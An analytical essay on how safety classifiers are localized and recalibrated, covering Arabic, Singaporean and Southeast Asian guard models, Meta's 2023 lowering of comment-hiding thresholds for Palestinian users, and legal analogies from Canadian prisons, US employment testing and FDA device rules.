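The team started with answers that users of Fanar, an Arabic chatbot, had reported as out of line with prevailing Arab norms, and expanded these into a list of 27 topics. They include polygamy, male guardianship laws, the equality of men and women, apostasy, secularism and homosexuality. Complaints are a good way to find out what offends people, but this method would overlook a user who found an answer too conservative.

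The researchers then had language models write questions on these topics and answer them under two instructions. One was to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values, and the other was to respect "contemporary Western liberal democratic values", including gender equality and freedom of expression. They wanted the second set of answers to supply examples of poor cultural fit. The labels came from a panel of language models acting as judges, not from the instructions.

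An answer's harmlessness label is the judges' average rating, while its culture label is the lowest rating any judge gave, so a single low rating is enough to make the culture label low. If four judges rate an answer 5, 5, 5 and 2, it gets 4.25 for harmlessness and 2 for culture.

This makes the culture scale stricter even when the judges are equally careful on both. If each of four judges had a 10% chance of wrongly giving a good answer a low rating, and they erred independently, the answer would get a low label 34% of the time. Real judges probably share some of their errors, which would reduce that figure. Fatehkia and colleagues don't explain why they used the minimum. Their choice would make sense if overlooking an offence were much worse than wrongly calling an answer offensive, but they made that judgment about which error is worse before any operator chose a threshold.

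An operator can't fully undo this by choosing a more lenient threshold, because taking the minimum rating also changes how the answers rank. An answer that all four judges rate 3 gets a culture label of 3, so it ranks higher than the answer in the example above, which got a 2 even though three of its four judges thought it was perfect.

To test the culture score, three people with doctorates in the social sciences, two based in Egypt and one in Sudan, rated 1,448 answers. Each differed from the average of the other two by about 0.80 points. The largest version of FanarGuard differed from the average of all three by 0.79, which Fatehkia and colleagues present as better agreement than the raters had with each other. The comparison slightly favours the model, since an average of three people is steadier than an average of two. The raters did better on another measure of agreement, where 1 is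 perfect, scoring 0.64 to the model's 0.54. One of the four judges, a general-purpose language model not specially trained for the task, did almost as well as FanarGuard on both measures.

FanarGuard learned from the judges' scores, and the judges also followed different instructions from the human raters. The raters were asked mostly about respect, and were to give the lowest score to answers that were offensive to Arabs, Islam or Arab traditions. The judges were also asked about agreement with cultural and religious values. They were to give the lowest score to answers that promote views in conflict with core values of either kind, and a middling 3 to an answer that "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms". A polite argument for equal inheritance could therefore score well on the raters' scale and badly on the judges'.

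### Local comments, artificial prompts and translations

Three other projects differ mainly in where they got their examples and rules. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built for government services. More than three quarters of its 26,207 training texts are comments from local forums, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and slang.

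Their experiments give the clearest evidence that local data help a classifier interpret local comments. A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3 (out of 100), compared with 45.3 for one trained only on public English datasets. The team had relabelled the English texts under its own definitions, so the difference probably comes from language and subject matter rather than different norms. Machine translation was a poor substitute for local data. When the team added translated Malay and Tamil comments to the training data, F1 on one Tamil test fell from 50.9 to 23.1, perhaps because the translations lost the toxicity or the context.

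The team used three language models to label the comments, chosen from six candidates because they agreed most closely with six human annotators. The models' written instructions take the list of protected traits from Singapore's constitution and its fair employment guidelines, neither of which includes sexuality. Under these instructions, abuse aimed at someone's religion is "hateful", but abuse aimed at gay people is an "insult". An operator that blocks anything unsafe would block both, but one that blocks only hateful content would let the homophobic abuse through.

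Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) needed far more data for *SEA-Guard* because they wanted one classifier for eight languages used in Southeast Asia. They used language models to generate all of it, about 870,000 examples per language on 53 topics ranging from food to territorial disputes. To vary the prompts, they had the model write as different people, such as a foreign visitor or a local teenager. A language model then judged each example ten times, and the team averaged the verdicts.

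SEA-Guard's instructions put attacks on cultural beliefs, and disrespect for them, in the same harmful category as dangerous or illegal acts, so it has no separate culture score. The team had 32 native speakers check 100 examples each, and about 8% of the examples had both poor writing and unreliable labels. Only two of the checkers were Thai and two Filipino, which is enough to find obvious mistakes but hardly enough to settle what either country considers disrespectful.

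On a benchmark of prompts about Southeast Asian culture, the largest SEA-Guard model averaged 80.0 out of 100 and LionGuard 2 averaged 65.7. Part of this gap must come from language, since LionGuard 2 was not meant for Thai or Burmese. But a classifier that doesn't count cultural disrespect as a harm will also lose points on a test that does, no matter how well it handles the language.

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA took almost the opposite approach in *CultureGuard*. They started with an English safety dataset and had a language model replace its cultural references. In the version for India, a request for jokes about Jews became a request for jokes about Sardars (Sikhs). They then machine-translated the examples into eight languages. They kept an adapted example only if a panel of models gave it the same safety label as the English original.

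Joshi and colleagues say that perceptions of harm depend on culture, but their filter discards any example whose label changes with the culture. CultureGuard can therefore learn the terms people in another country use to insult each other, but not how their view of what is insulting differs. The team admits that its fixed list of harms may miss culture-specific ones. The adaptation step raised the average F1 on eight tests only from 81.69 to 82.78. Those tests mostly measure whether a model recognises familiar harms in other languages, so they would show little benefit from learning local norms.

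| Classifier | Where the definition of harm came from | Training data | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWGuard | Llama Guard's categories, plus a company laboratory's rule on what to leave unblocked | Local posts and chats, with some artificial harmful prompts | 665 prompts from the same collection |
| FanarGuard | A research institute in Qatar, starting from user complaints | Public safety data and artificial cultural questions, translated into Arabic | Safety benchmarks, and 1,448 answers rated by three people |
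| LionGuard 2 | A government agency, partly from national law | Mostly local forum comments | 17 benchmarks, most of them Singaporean |
| SEA-Guard | A research team's general criteria, applied by a language model | Artificial prompts and answers | Regional and general safety benchmarks |
| CultureGuard | The categories of an existing English dataset | English data, adapted and machine-translated | Multilingual safety benchmarks |

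### Whose norms count as local?

Accuracy is a strong argument for local classifiers. Llama Guard missed 44% of the harmful Taiwanese prompts, and neither a new threshold nor a score correction could have made it recognize forum slang. Chu and colleagues also argue that communities should set their own standards rather than "accepting boundaries imposed by dominant languages". This is persuasive because operators have no neutral classifier to use instead. A Taiwanese company that uses Qwen3Guard at its strict setting adopts someone else's view of which political topics are too sensitive to discuss.

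However, a company, an institute or a government agency wrote the rules for each of these classifiers, and no community voted on them. People within a community also disagree, as Saakyan's study of raters showed, but Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately left such differences out. They wanted norms widely recognised in Arab societies, and concentrated on topics where an Arab and a Western answer would differ sharply.

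This framing makes Arab dissenters look like foreigners. A Jordanian feminist and a Swedish one might give the same answer about guardianship, and both would be scored on the culture scale as departing from Arab norms. The guidelines for the Egyptian and Sudanese raters list "Can women travel alone without permission?" as a question whose answer depends strongly on culture. Under the judges' instructions, an answer that says yes and explains how could get a 1, and a careful account of both views could get a 3. An operator that blocks answers scoring below 3.5 would then block both, even when the person asking is a woman who wants to travel.

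A norm can look more widely shared than it is when people who disagree stay silent. People who have left their religion, or who are gay, may not dare to complain about an answer or contradict a survey. A classifier built from what others say will then count their silence as agreement, much as a growth chart based on deprived children treats their height as normal. In FanarGuard's test, some of the sharpest disagreements between raters concerned plain factual questions, such as how Western countries regulate LGBTQ matters. Fatehkia and colleagues suspect that some raters were uncomfortable judging these questions.

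Minorities can also suffer from ordinary classification errors, which everyone can agree to fix because no norm is in dispute. On 391 test prompts written by native speakers, LionGuard 2 was right 85.5% of the time in Chinese and 79.5% in Malay, but only 40.7% in Tamil, the language of a small minority in Singapore. Two thirds of the Tamil prompts were unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have done better. Tan and colleagues report the weakness and plan to look for better Tamil data.

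Local knowledge can help classifiers protect minorities too. TWGuard catches the remark about gay people dying out, which Llama Guard missed. Tasawong and colleagues describe a prompt that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim, which existing guard models let through.

The effect of a local rule depends largely on whether it blocks more or less than the one it replaces. Taiwan's rule on political prompts mostly removes blocks, so people with unpopular opinions are freer to discuss them. Its main danger is that it may let through some abuse. A rule against answers that conflict with majority values adds blocks, mainly for people who don't share those values. Developers should need much stronger reasons for this kind of rule, especially if they describe it to users as a safety measure.

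### Do separate scores answer the objection?

Separate scores make this kind of rule easier to see. If an operator records both scores, an outsider can count the answers blocked for culture alone and read a sample of them. With a single score like SEA-Guard's, an answer about apostasy and one about bomb-making could both appear only as "harmful".

Separate scores for safety and culture also allow different settings for different uses. A religious school could set a high culture threshold, while a university library could ignore the culture score and still block instructions for making weapons. Fatehkia and colleagues mention that end users, as well as developers, might set thresholds. If users set the culture threshold, people who want answers that respect traditional norms could have them without imposing them on anyone else, which would answer most of the objection.

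FanarGuard's two scores overlap, though. Judges rating harmlessness are instructed to consider ordinary safety and also "alignment with Arab culture and Islamic values". An answer that is highly disrespectful to that culture or those values fits the description of "extremely harmful". The library that ignored the culture score would therefore still apply some cultural norms through the harmlessness score, probably without knowing it.

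Developers could fix this by removing culture from the harmlessness instructions and labelling the data again. Until then, an operator can check for the problem by collecting answers that contradict a traditional norm but pose no physical, legal or psychological danger, and comparing their harmlessness scores with those of similar answers that respect the norm. If the answers that contradict the norm score lower, cultural norms are affecting the safety score.

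Even a clean culture score would reduce a population's disagreements to a single number. Suppose half of a panel of local raters give an answer 5 and the other half give it 1. The average is 3, the same as for an answer that everyone finds slightly awkward, and the minimum is 1, the same as for an answer that everyone finds offensive. An operator would learn more from the spread of ratings, broken down by groups such as women, religious minorities and younger people. FanarGuard's developers could not have reported this with only three human raters, and four language models cannot replace the missing raters.

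## What happened when Meta lowered its threshold for one region?

A local classifier takes months to build, but an operator can change a threshold almost immediately. Meta did so twice in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel on the 7th and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. Both changes made Instagram hide more comments, and the second applied only to the Palestinian territories.

### From 80% to 25%

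Instagram normally hides a comment as hostile if Meta's classifier rates it at least 80% likely to break the rules. A hidden comment moves to the bottom of the list, and readers have to click to see it. After the attack, comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories increased five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, summarising a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta cut the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East. This worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but hateful comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta cut the threshold to 25% there. A spokesperson said more Palestinian comments broke the rules, and Meta had to lower the threshold to match its results elsewhere.

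Some Meta staff objected. The *Journal*'s *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) quotes a post from an internal forum for Muslim employees: "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment." Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world. An engineer also worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users", according to leaked messages described in the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*. Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened its moderation of Palestinians' comments, and said a "spike in hateful content" had made this necessary.

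It is not publicly known who approved the changes. Schechner and colleagues attribute the first change to unnamed managers and the second simply to Meta. The engineer's messages refer to an order, but the BBC doesn't say who gave it or whether anyone estimated beforehand how many harmless comments Instagram would hide.

Meta also lowered the thresholds at which its systems remove posts altogether. The Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, lists the affected policies as graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. These changes covered content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board's decisions give no percentages, so the 40% and 25% figures apply only to hidden comments.

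### What the numbers imply

If the scores were calibrated, the cost formula gives these relative costs for Meta's three thresholds.

| Where | Threshold | Implied cost of a wrongly hidden comment (a missed hateful one = 1) | Harmless share of comments scoring exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | 80% | 4 | 20% |
| Much of the Middle East | 40% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Palestinian territories | 25% | 0.33 | 75% |

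The weight given to a false positive relative to a missed violation falls twelvefold in total: sixfold from the region-wide threshold cut and twofold from the further cut for Palestinians alone. The second cut caused the protests because it treated one population differently, though the first was larger.

The other possibility is that Meta weighed the two errors as before, but the odds that a comment with a given score was hateful had risen twelvefold. For that to happen, a larger share of comments has to be hateful, or hateful comments have to become harder for the classifier to recognise. A surge in comments alone wouldn't raise the odds. If the number of comments rises tenfold and the same share are hateful, readers see ten times as much hate, but a comment that scores 25% is no more likely to be hateful than before.

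Meta could reasonably have changed how it weighed wrongly hidden comments against missed ones. Hiding a comment is milder than deleting it, and a threat may do more damage during a war. The Board also mentions that Meta had limited capacity for human review. When the queue is much longer, moderators are less likely to catch a comment that the filter missed, so each miss does more harm. None of this shows that twelve was the right factor, or that Palestinians needed a different one from Lebanese users.

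Meta has given two explanations. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision attributes the lower removal thresholds to Meta giving priority to safety, which is openly a judgment about which errors are worse. Meta told the *Journal* that it was matching results in other places, which sounds more technical but also involves a judgment. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 comments are hateful in one country and 40 in another, and the filter catches half of them in both. Readers see 10 hateful comments in the first country and 20 in the second. To cut the 20 to 10, the filter has to catch three quarters of the hateful comments there, so the operator lowers the threshold and hides more harmless comments too. People who wrote nothing hateful then lose more of their comments because of what others in their country wrote. An operator might defend that in an emergency, but the lower threshold doesn't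 correct an error.

### Could a weak classifier justify a lower threshold?

A better defence of the lower threshold would be that the classifier performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic. If it failed to detect local insults, it would give hateful comments low scores, and the filter would miss most of them at a threshold of 80%. Lowering the threshold would then only make the filter as effective in Palestinian Arabic as it already was elsewhere.

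Meta had good reason to suspect a weakness of this kind. In 2021, after complaints about Meta's moderation during an earlier outbreak of violence, the Oversight Board asked for an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published its findings in September 2022. BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and the classifiers had learned from the decisions of human reviewers who often didn't know it well. BSR found several cases of unintentional bias, but no sign that Meta meant to harm any group.

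The same audit also weakens the defence, because it found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. The audit could not adjust for differences in how often each group broke the rules, because Meta had no figures for individual countries. A classifier that performs poorly on a dialect can both miss hateful comments and remove harmless ones, and lowering the threshold reduces the first mistake but increases the second. The next table is an invented example with 1,000 comments from each dialect, 100 of them hateful.

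| Dialect and threshold | Hateful comments hidden (of 100) | Harmless comments hidden (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood, 80% | 70 | 15 |
| Poorly understood, 80% | 30 | 8 |
| Poorly understood, 25% | 70 | 90 |

With the lower threshold, the filter catches the same share of hate in both dialects, but it hides six times as many harmless comments in the dialect it classifies less accurately. An operator who reported only the share of hate caught could truthfully say that the results were the same for both.

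Some older evidence also suggests that Meta's systems overestimated harm in Arabic. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites internal documents from 2020 in which engineers found that more than three quarters of the Arabic content automatically removed for promoting terrorism had been wrongly labelled. If the comment classifier had a similar fault in 2023, the right correction would have been to raise its threshold. But those removals fell under a different policy, and Meta may have improved its systems since.

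The timing is harder to explain, because the classifier would have misclassified Palestinian Arabic in September 2023 as well, and would continue to do so after the war. A threshold that corrected for this should have been permanent, but Meta described its changes as temporary. The war may have brought slogans and coded insults that were new to the classifier. If so, Meta could have shown this by having speakers of the dialect label a sample.

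### No scores for Hebrew comments

In May 2021 Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew, and BSR concluded that this was partly why Meta missed more harmful content in Hebrew. Meta (2022) replied that it had since launched a Hebrew classifier. Meta (2023) marked the recommendation "complete" in a September progress report, a few weeks before the attack.

In October the company admitted internally that it had not been using this classifier on Instagram comments because it didn't have enough data for it to work properly. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* cites this detail from the *Journal*. Lowering a classifier's threshold has no effect on comments it doesn't score, so neither cut would have hidden more Hebrew comments unless another system was checking them. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, told The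 Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew that was still online.

Meta hasn't said how it measured the results it was trying to match. If it used its own classifiers to measure the amount of hate in each place, it wouldn't have counted hateful Hebrew comments, and Israel would have looked calmer than it was.

BSR had also suggested that Meta consider a separate classifier for Arabic dialects. Meta settled on software that identifies a post's dialect so that the post can go to a reviewer who understands it. This helps with posts that a person reviews, but it doesn't make the hostile speech score more accurate. Meta (2024) says it improved its routing of Arabic content and added Hebrew moderators after October 7. The full dialect-routing system started in November 2024.

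### Evidence of wrongful removals

In December 2023, the Oversight Board decided two cases about the war. In the first, an Instagram user had posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's automated systems removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal. After the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the video again and restored it with a warning screen because it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. Meta said that even if it did, the video should have stayed up with a warning, because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

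The Oversight Board said that the lower thresholds may have contributed to this mistake. But they may have made no difference, because Meta rejected the appeal on the basis of the classifier's "high confidence level", and a video with a high enough score would have been removed under the old threshold too. The Board also noted that Meta's systems did not seem able to put a warning on a graphic video posted to condemn violence, an exception that Meta's policy allows. Changing the threshold would not have fixed that.

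The second case is about a change of definition. In the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a user had posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, to show people what had happened on October 7. Meta removed it because it matched a video in a bank of banned footage. Meta's rules then prohibited such images even when shared to condemn the attack. From about October 20, Meta allowed them with a warning, at first only for accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to other users on November 16 but didn't announce it publicly until December 5.

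The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not a general policy of removing graphic posts when in doubt if they document possible war crimes. It gave Meta some credit for suspending "strikes", the penalties that add up to account restrictions, when its systems removed a video because it matched banned footage. Suspending strikes makes a false positive less harmful, which supports a somewhat lower threshold. But the post is still removed, and the Board concluded that suspending strikes did not do enough to protect people reporting on the war.

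On December 11, more than nine weeks after the attack, Meta still had not restored the old thresholds, although its original reasons for lowering them had weakened. The Board pointed out that by November, when the user posted the hospital video, Meta no longer faced the problem of attackers broadcasting their own atrocities, while journalists had little access to Gaza and the world depended on posts by people living there.

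Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) contains the largest collection of cases. The organisation asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of censorship on either side, and confirmed 1,050 on Instagram and Facebook from October and November 2023. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestine. The organisation warns that this split may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship, since people chose whether to send in their cases. The collection is strong evidence that Meta made many mistakes. It is weak evidence about the regional threshold because the posts came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, so the cut to 25% can't have caused most of the cases.

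The BBC compared reactions, comments and shares on news organisations' Facebook pages in the years before and after October 7. They fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets, but rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones and nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. A general problem with Arabic therefore doesn't explain the fall. But Meta made several other changes at the time, including new limits on who could comment on Facebook posts in the region, so these figures don't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to a changed threshold.

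### The figures Meta didn't publish

Meta could have settled much of this with a fairly small study. People who know each dialect would use the existing rules to label a few hundred Palestinian comments with scores near 25%, and a similar number from the rest of the region with scores near 40%. If about 80% of the Palestinian comments were hateful, rather than 25%, the lower threshold only corrected for scores that were too low. The second sample would show whether a Palestinian comment at 25% was as likely to be hateful as one from elsewhere in the region at 40%. If Meta weighed errors alike across the region, calibration could justify the separate threshold only if those likelihoods matched. A third sample, of comments that stayed visible, would show how much hate each threshold missed.

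Meta probably had some of this information. When BSR recommended a system for measuring wrongful removals and missed violations during a crisis, Meta answered that it already monitored both closely.

In December 2023, Warren asked Meta to list every threshold it had changed for a particular country or territory in the past five years, with the dates, languages, reasons and number of posts affected. She also asked how many removals it had reversed on appeal. According to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024), Meta replied that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack. Meta didn't give separate figures for each language or for removals and warnings, and the total doesn't show how many of the decisions were wrong. Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote again in March 2024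 to say that Meta had provided none of the data they needed.

The Board's two decisions contained no formal recommendations, and Meta said it would therefore publish no further updates on the hostage case, PBS reported. A year later, Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

### Higher thresholds for everyone

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would instead require much more confidence before its automated systems removed a post. The systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. The Oversight Board responded in April by urging Meta to check whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries at war.

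Raising the threshold everywhere could easily affect language groups unequally. If a classifier gives hateful comments in one dialect lower scores than similar comments in English, a higher threshold will let through a larger share of the hate in that dialect. Whether a single global threshold treats people equally depends on the same unpublished error rates, even though it looks more even-handed than the cuts of 2023.

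Meta (2025) reported in its final update on the audit that it had carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. It dropped the one that would have helped most here, which was to develop a way to track how much hateful content targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. The company cited limited resources and said other policy changes took priority.

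## Who has the authority to approve a recalibration?

Meta lowered its threshold for Palestinian comments without needing outside approval, and the Oversight Board could criticise its decisions only afterwards. Most companies that run a safety classifier likewise decide for themselves when to recalibrate it, within any limits the developer has built in.

Prisons, employers and makers of medical devices have less freedom. Canada's Supreme Court has told the prison service to check whether its risk scores are accurate for Indigenous people. The US Congress has banned employers from adjusting test scores by race. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets device makers get approval for some changes long before they make them.

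### A duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert belongs to the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began complaining about the tests that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used to judge whether he was a psychopath and how likely he was to reoffend. He eventually challenged five of them in court. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Officials considered the results when deciding his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

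The prison service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tests for Indigenous prisoners. It promised to get an independent opinion but never did. In 2005 it told Ewert that it was reviewing its tests, and the courts dismissed his first case partly because that review was under way. A later judge found no evidence that the service had completed the research.

Ewert won in the Supreme Court of Canada by seven judges to two (*Ewert v. Canada*, 2018). A federal law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about an offender is as accurate as possible. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, had testified that the tests probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he couldn't say whether the bias was small and tolerable or profound. A lower court had ruled against Ewert because this testimony didn't show that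 his scores were likely to be wrong.

The majority held that he had to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to find out. It had known of the concerns since 2000, and similar concerns had already led it to study some other tests and stop using them for Indigenous prisoners. Research on these five tests would have been difficult but feasible.

The majority also relied on a section of the same law that requires the service to respect cultural differences. Justice Wagner wrote that officials could no longer assume that identical treatment is fair to every prisoner. He added that an inaccurate test could endanger the public by underestimating risk. The two dissenting judges thought the duty of accuracy covered only record-keeping, so the service had to record a prisoner's test score correctly but did not have to study whether the test worked.

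Ewert lost his constitutional claims on the same evidence. To show that the tests were arbitrary, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the goal of predicting risk. His equality claim failed because nobody had shown that the tests overestimated that risk. Uncertainty about the size of a bias can be a good reason to investigate it, but it doesn't prove that the bias did harm.

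The Court only declared that the service had broken the law. It did not cancel any decision about Ewert, restore the trial judge's order against using his results, or send the case back for a hearing on further remedies. If the service wanted to keep using the tests, it had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous people, and by how much. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used the tests or stop using them. The Court left any recalibration to the service.

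This duty applies only to Canada's federal prisons, but a similar one would suit safety classifiers. Under a rule like *Ewert*'s, BSR's warning about Palestinian Arabic would have required Meta to test its classifiers on that dialect. Palestinian users would not have had to prove that the scores were wrong, which would have been very difficult because they could not see them.

### What followed the judgment

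Six years later, Canada's prison ombudsman reviewed progress in an annual report (Government of Canada, 2024). The prison service had not responded publicly to the judgment and was still using the tests. No test developed by or for Indigenous people had been validated, and there was no date for one.

The service had paid for an independent review of 91 studies covering 22 risk assessment tools. Most tools predicted reoffending and similar outcomes at least acceptably well for Indigenous people, but most were consistently less accurate for them than for others. The reviewers were most worried about tools that depend on facts a prisoner can't change, such as age at first admission to a federal prison. The ombudsman argues that such facts often reflect the effects of colonialism and make Indigenous prisoners look more dangerous.

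The prison service gives a more favourable account. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that the service's own studies, guided by a panel of outside academics, found that its Custody Rating Scale had "predictive validity" for every group examined, including Indigenous men and women. Officials use this scale to help set a new prisoner's security level. It was not one of the five tests in the case, so the finding doesn't address Ewert's complaint.

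Predictive validity doesn't show that the scale is well calibrated either. Suppose a score of 20 means a 30% chance of serious trouble for non-Indigenous prisoners but a 20% chance for Indigenous ones. If higher scores mean more trouble in both groups, the scale has predictive validity in both, even though it overestimates the risk from Indigenous prisoners. Canada's auditor general found in 2022 that officials placed Indigenous and Black offenders at higher security levels on admission at twice the average rate, according to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Systemic Barriers*. That gap doesn't prove the scale is miscalibrated, but it is a reason to check.

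Some groups are too small for this kind of check. A prison service official told a parliamentary committee that only 19 Black women were in federal custody, too few for a validation study, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. If half of the 19 reoffended, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 30% to over 70%. Safety classifiers have the same problem with languages few users write in. A rule that requires evidence should therefore specify what the operator must do when there isn't enough, such as sending borderline cases to a person who knows the language.

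By May 2026 the official description of the process had changed little. According to a briefing by the Correctional Service of Canada (2026), staff set security levels using assessment tools and professional judgment, and take an Indigenous prisoner's social history into account. The Court's ruling gave prisoners a way to challenge the tools' accuracy in court. It has done much less to produce better tools, partly because the Court set no deadline.

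### A ban on adjusting scores

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service adjusted scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) by group, as Ewert might have wanted the prison service to do with its own scores. Employers used the GATB to choose among job applicants. On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants scored about half a standard deviation below them. The service feared that employers would avoid the test, because US law requires employers to justify a selection method that rejects many more applicants from one racial group than from another.

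The Employment Service's solution was within-group scoring, also called race-norming, which compared each applicant only with people of the same group. Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* gives an example for skilled jobs. A raw score of 300 exceeded the scores of 79% of Black test-takers in the comparison sample but only 38% of the mainly white and Asian group. The same raw score of 300 therefore became 79 for a Black applicant and 38 for a white applicant. The Employment Service sent applicants to employers in order of these percentiles and did not tell employers the applicants' groups.

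The Justice Department threatened to sue, calling this discrimination against white applicants. In 1986 the two agencies agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had examined it.

In 1989, the committee recommended keeping some form of adjustment. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* includes one of the committee's examples, a study of 136 carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work.

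| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The first two rows suggest that the test was unfair to Black carpenters. Half of the good Black carpenters failed, compared with about one in seven good white carpenters, and poor white workers were much more likely to pass than poor Black ones. The last row suggests the opposite, because a pass was weaker evidence of good work for a Black carpenter. Chouldechova later found the same conflict in COMPAS scores, between equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for each group. The numbers are small, the pass marks were arbitrary, and the supervisors' ratings may themselves have been biased.

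The committee gave more weight to the first row. The test was only a modest predictor of job performance (a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect), and the committee thought it wrong that groups already held back by discrimination should bear more of its errors. It also described an adjustment that depends on how accurate the test is:

points added = (1 − r²) × m

Here r is the correlation between test scores and job performance, and m is the gap between the groups' average scores. If m is one standard deviation and r is 0.3, the adjustment adds 0.91 standard deviations, nearly the whole gap. It would add only 0.19 if r were 0.9, and nothing if the test predicted performance perfectly.

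The committee estimated that within-group scoring would reduce predictive accuracy only slightly. A raw-score cutoff that admitted the top 20% of majority applicants would admit only about 4% of minority applicants. Within-group scoring would raise that to 20%, while the correlation between scores and performance would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20. On less favourable assumptions, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18, which matters more to an employer with ten or twenty good candidates for every job.

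The committee found that the test, if anything, slightly overestimated how well Black workers would do, so a correction would have lowered their scores. Within-group scoring raised them, to change who was harmed by the test's mistakes. It was therefore not a score correction in the sense used for safety classifiers.

Gottfredson's main charge is that the committee presented this political choice as a scientific finding. She also calculated that, with an adjustment, 14 of the 16 good Black carpenters would pass, about the same rate as for good white carpenters, but 17 of the 31 Black carpenters who passed would be poor workers. She adds that high-scoring minority applicants gain most, although the committee had justified the adjustment by citing unfairness to good workers with low scores.

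Her charge is partly right. The committee said that selection errors gave "scientific grounds" for adjusting scores, though the data showed only the disadvantages of each choice. But it also wrote openly that statistics alone couldn't settle what was fair, and it considered social policy when making its recommendation. The secrecy of the original system is harder to defend. Gottfredson says that applicants were never told about the adjustment, and that few employers understood it even if someone explained it. The committee also worried that employers would assume two people with the same reported score had the same raw score and would do equally good work.

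Congress decided this question for employment tests in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which is still in force. The Act forbids employers to adjust the results of job-related tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. According to Gottfredson, the ban had strong public support and almost no opposition in Congress.

The ban applies whatever the employer's reason for adjusting scores. Even if a test underestimated how well one group would perform, an employer could not add points to that group's scores and would have to improve or replace the test. A similar law for safety classifiers would have stopped Meta from setting a lower threshold for Palestinians. Depending on its wording, it could also have stopped Meta from correcting scores that were too high for Palestinian Arabic. To prevent the lower threshold but not the correction,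 lawmakers would have to ban separate thresholds and allow score corrections that an outsider can check.

### Permission in advance

FDA has a more flexible system for medical devices that use AI. A maker normally needs new authorisation before it significantly changes a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, it can describe future changes in its original application, and FDA authorises them together with the device. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains this system in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

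Vecchione summarises the three parts of a plan in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their likely effects. The second part does most to protect patients, because the maker must commit to a test before seeing the results.

The FDA allows a change to be the same on every device or to vary, for example between hospitals, but the maker must say which. A plan can also cover some changes for a particular group of patients, such as retraining the software once the maker has enough data about them. But the device must keep its intended use, and a maker that departs from the plan may need a new authorisation.

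An operator could write a similar plan for a safety classifier. To correct scores in a new country, for example, the operator might commit to having local speakers label 1,000 messages, fitting the correction to half of them and testing it on the other half. It would introduce the correction only if the calibration error fell below 5 percentage points and the classifier missed no more threats than before. Otherwise, it would keep the old scores and send doubtful messages to human reviewers.

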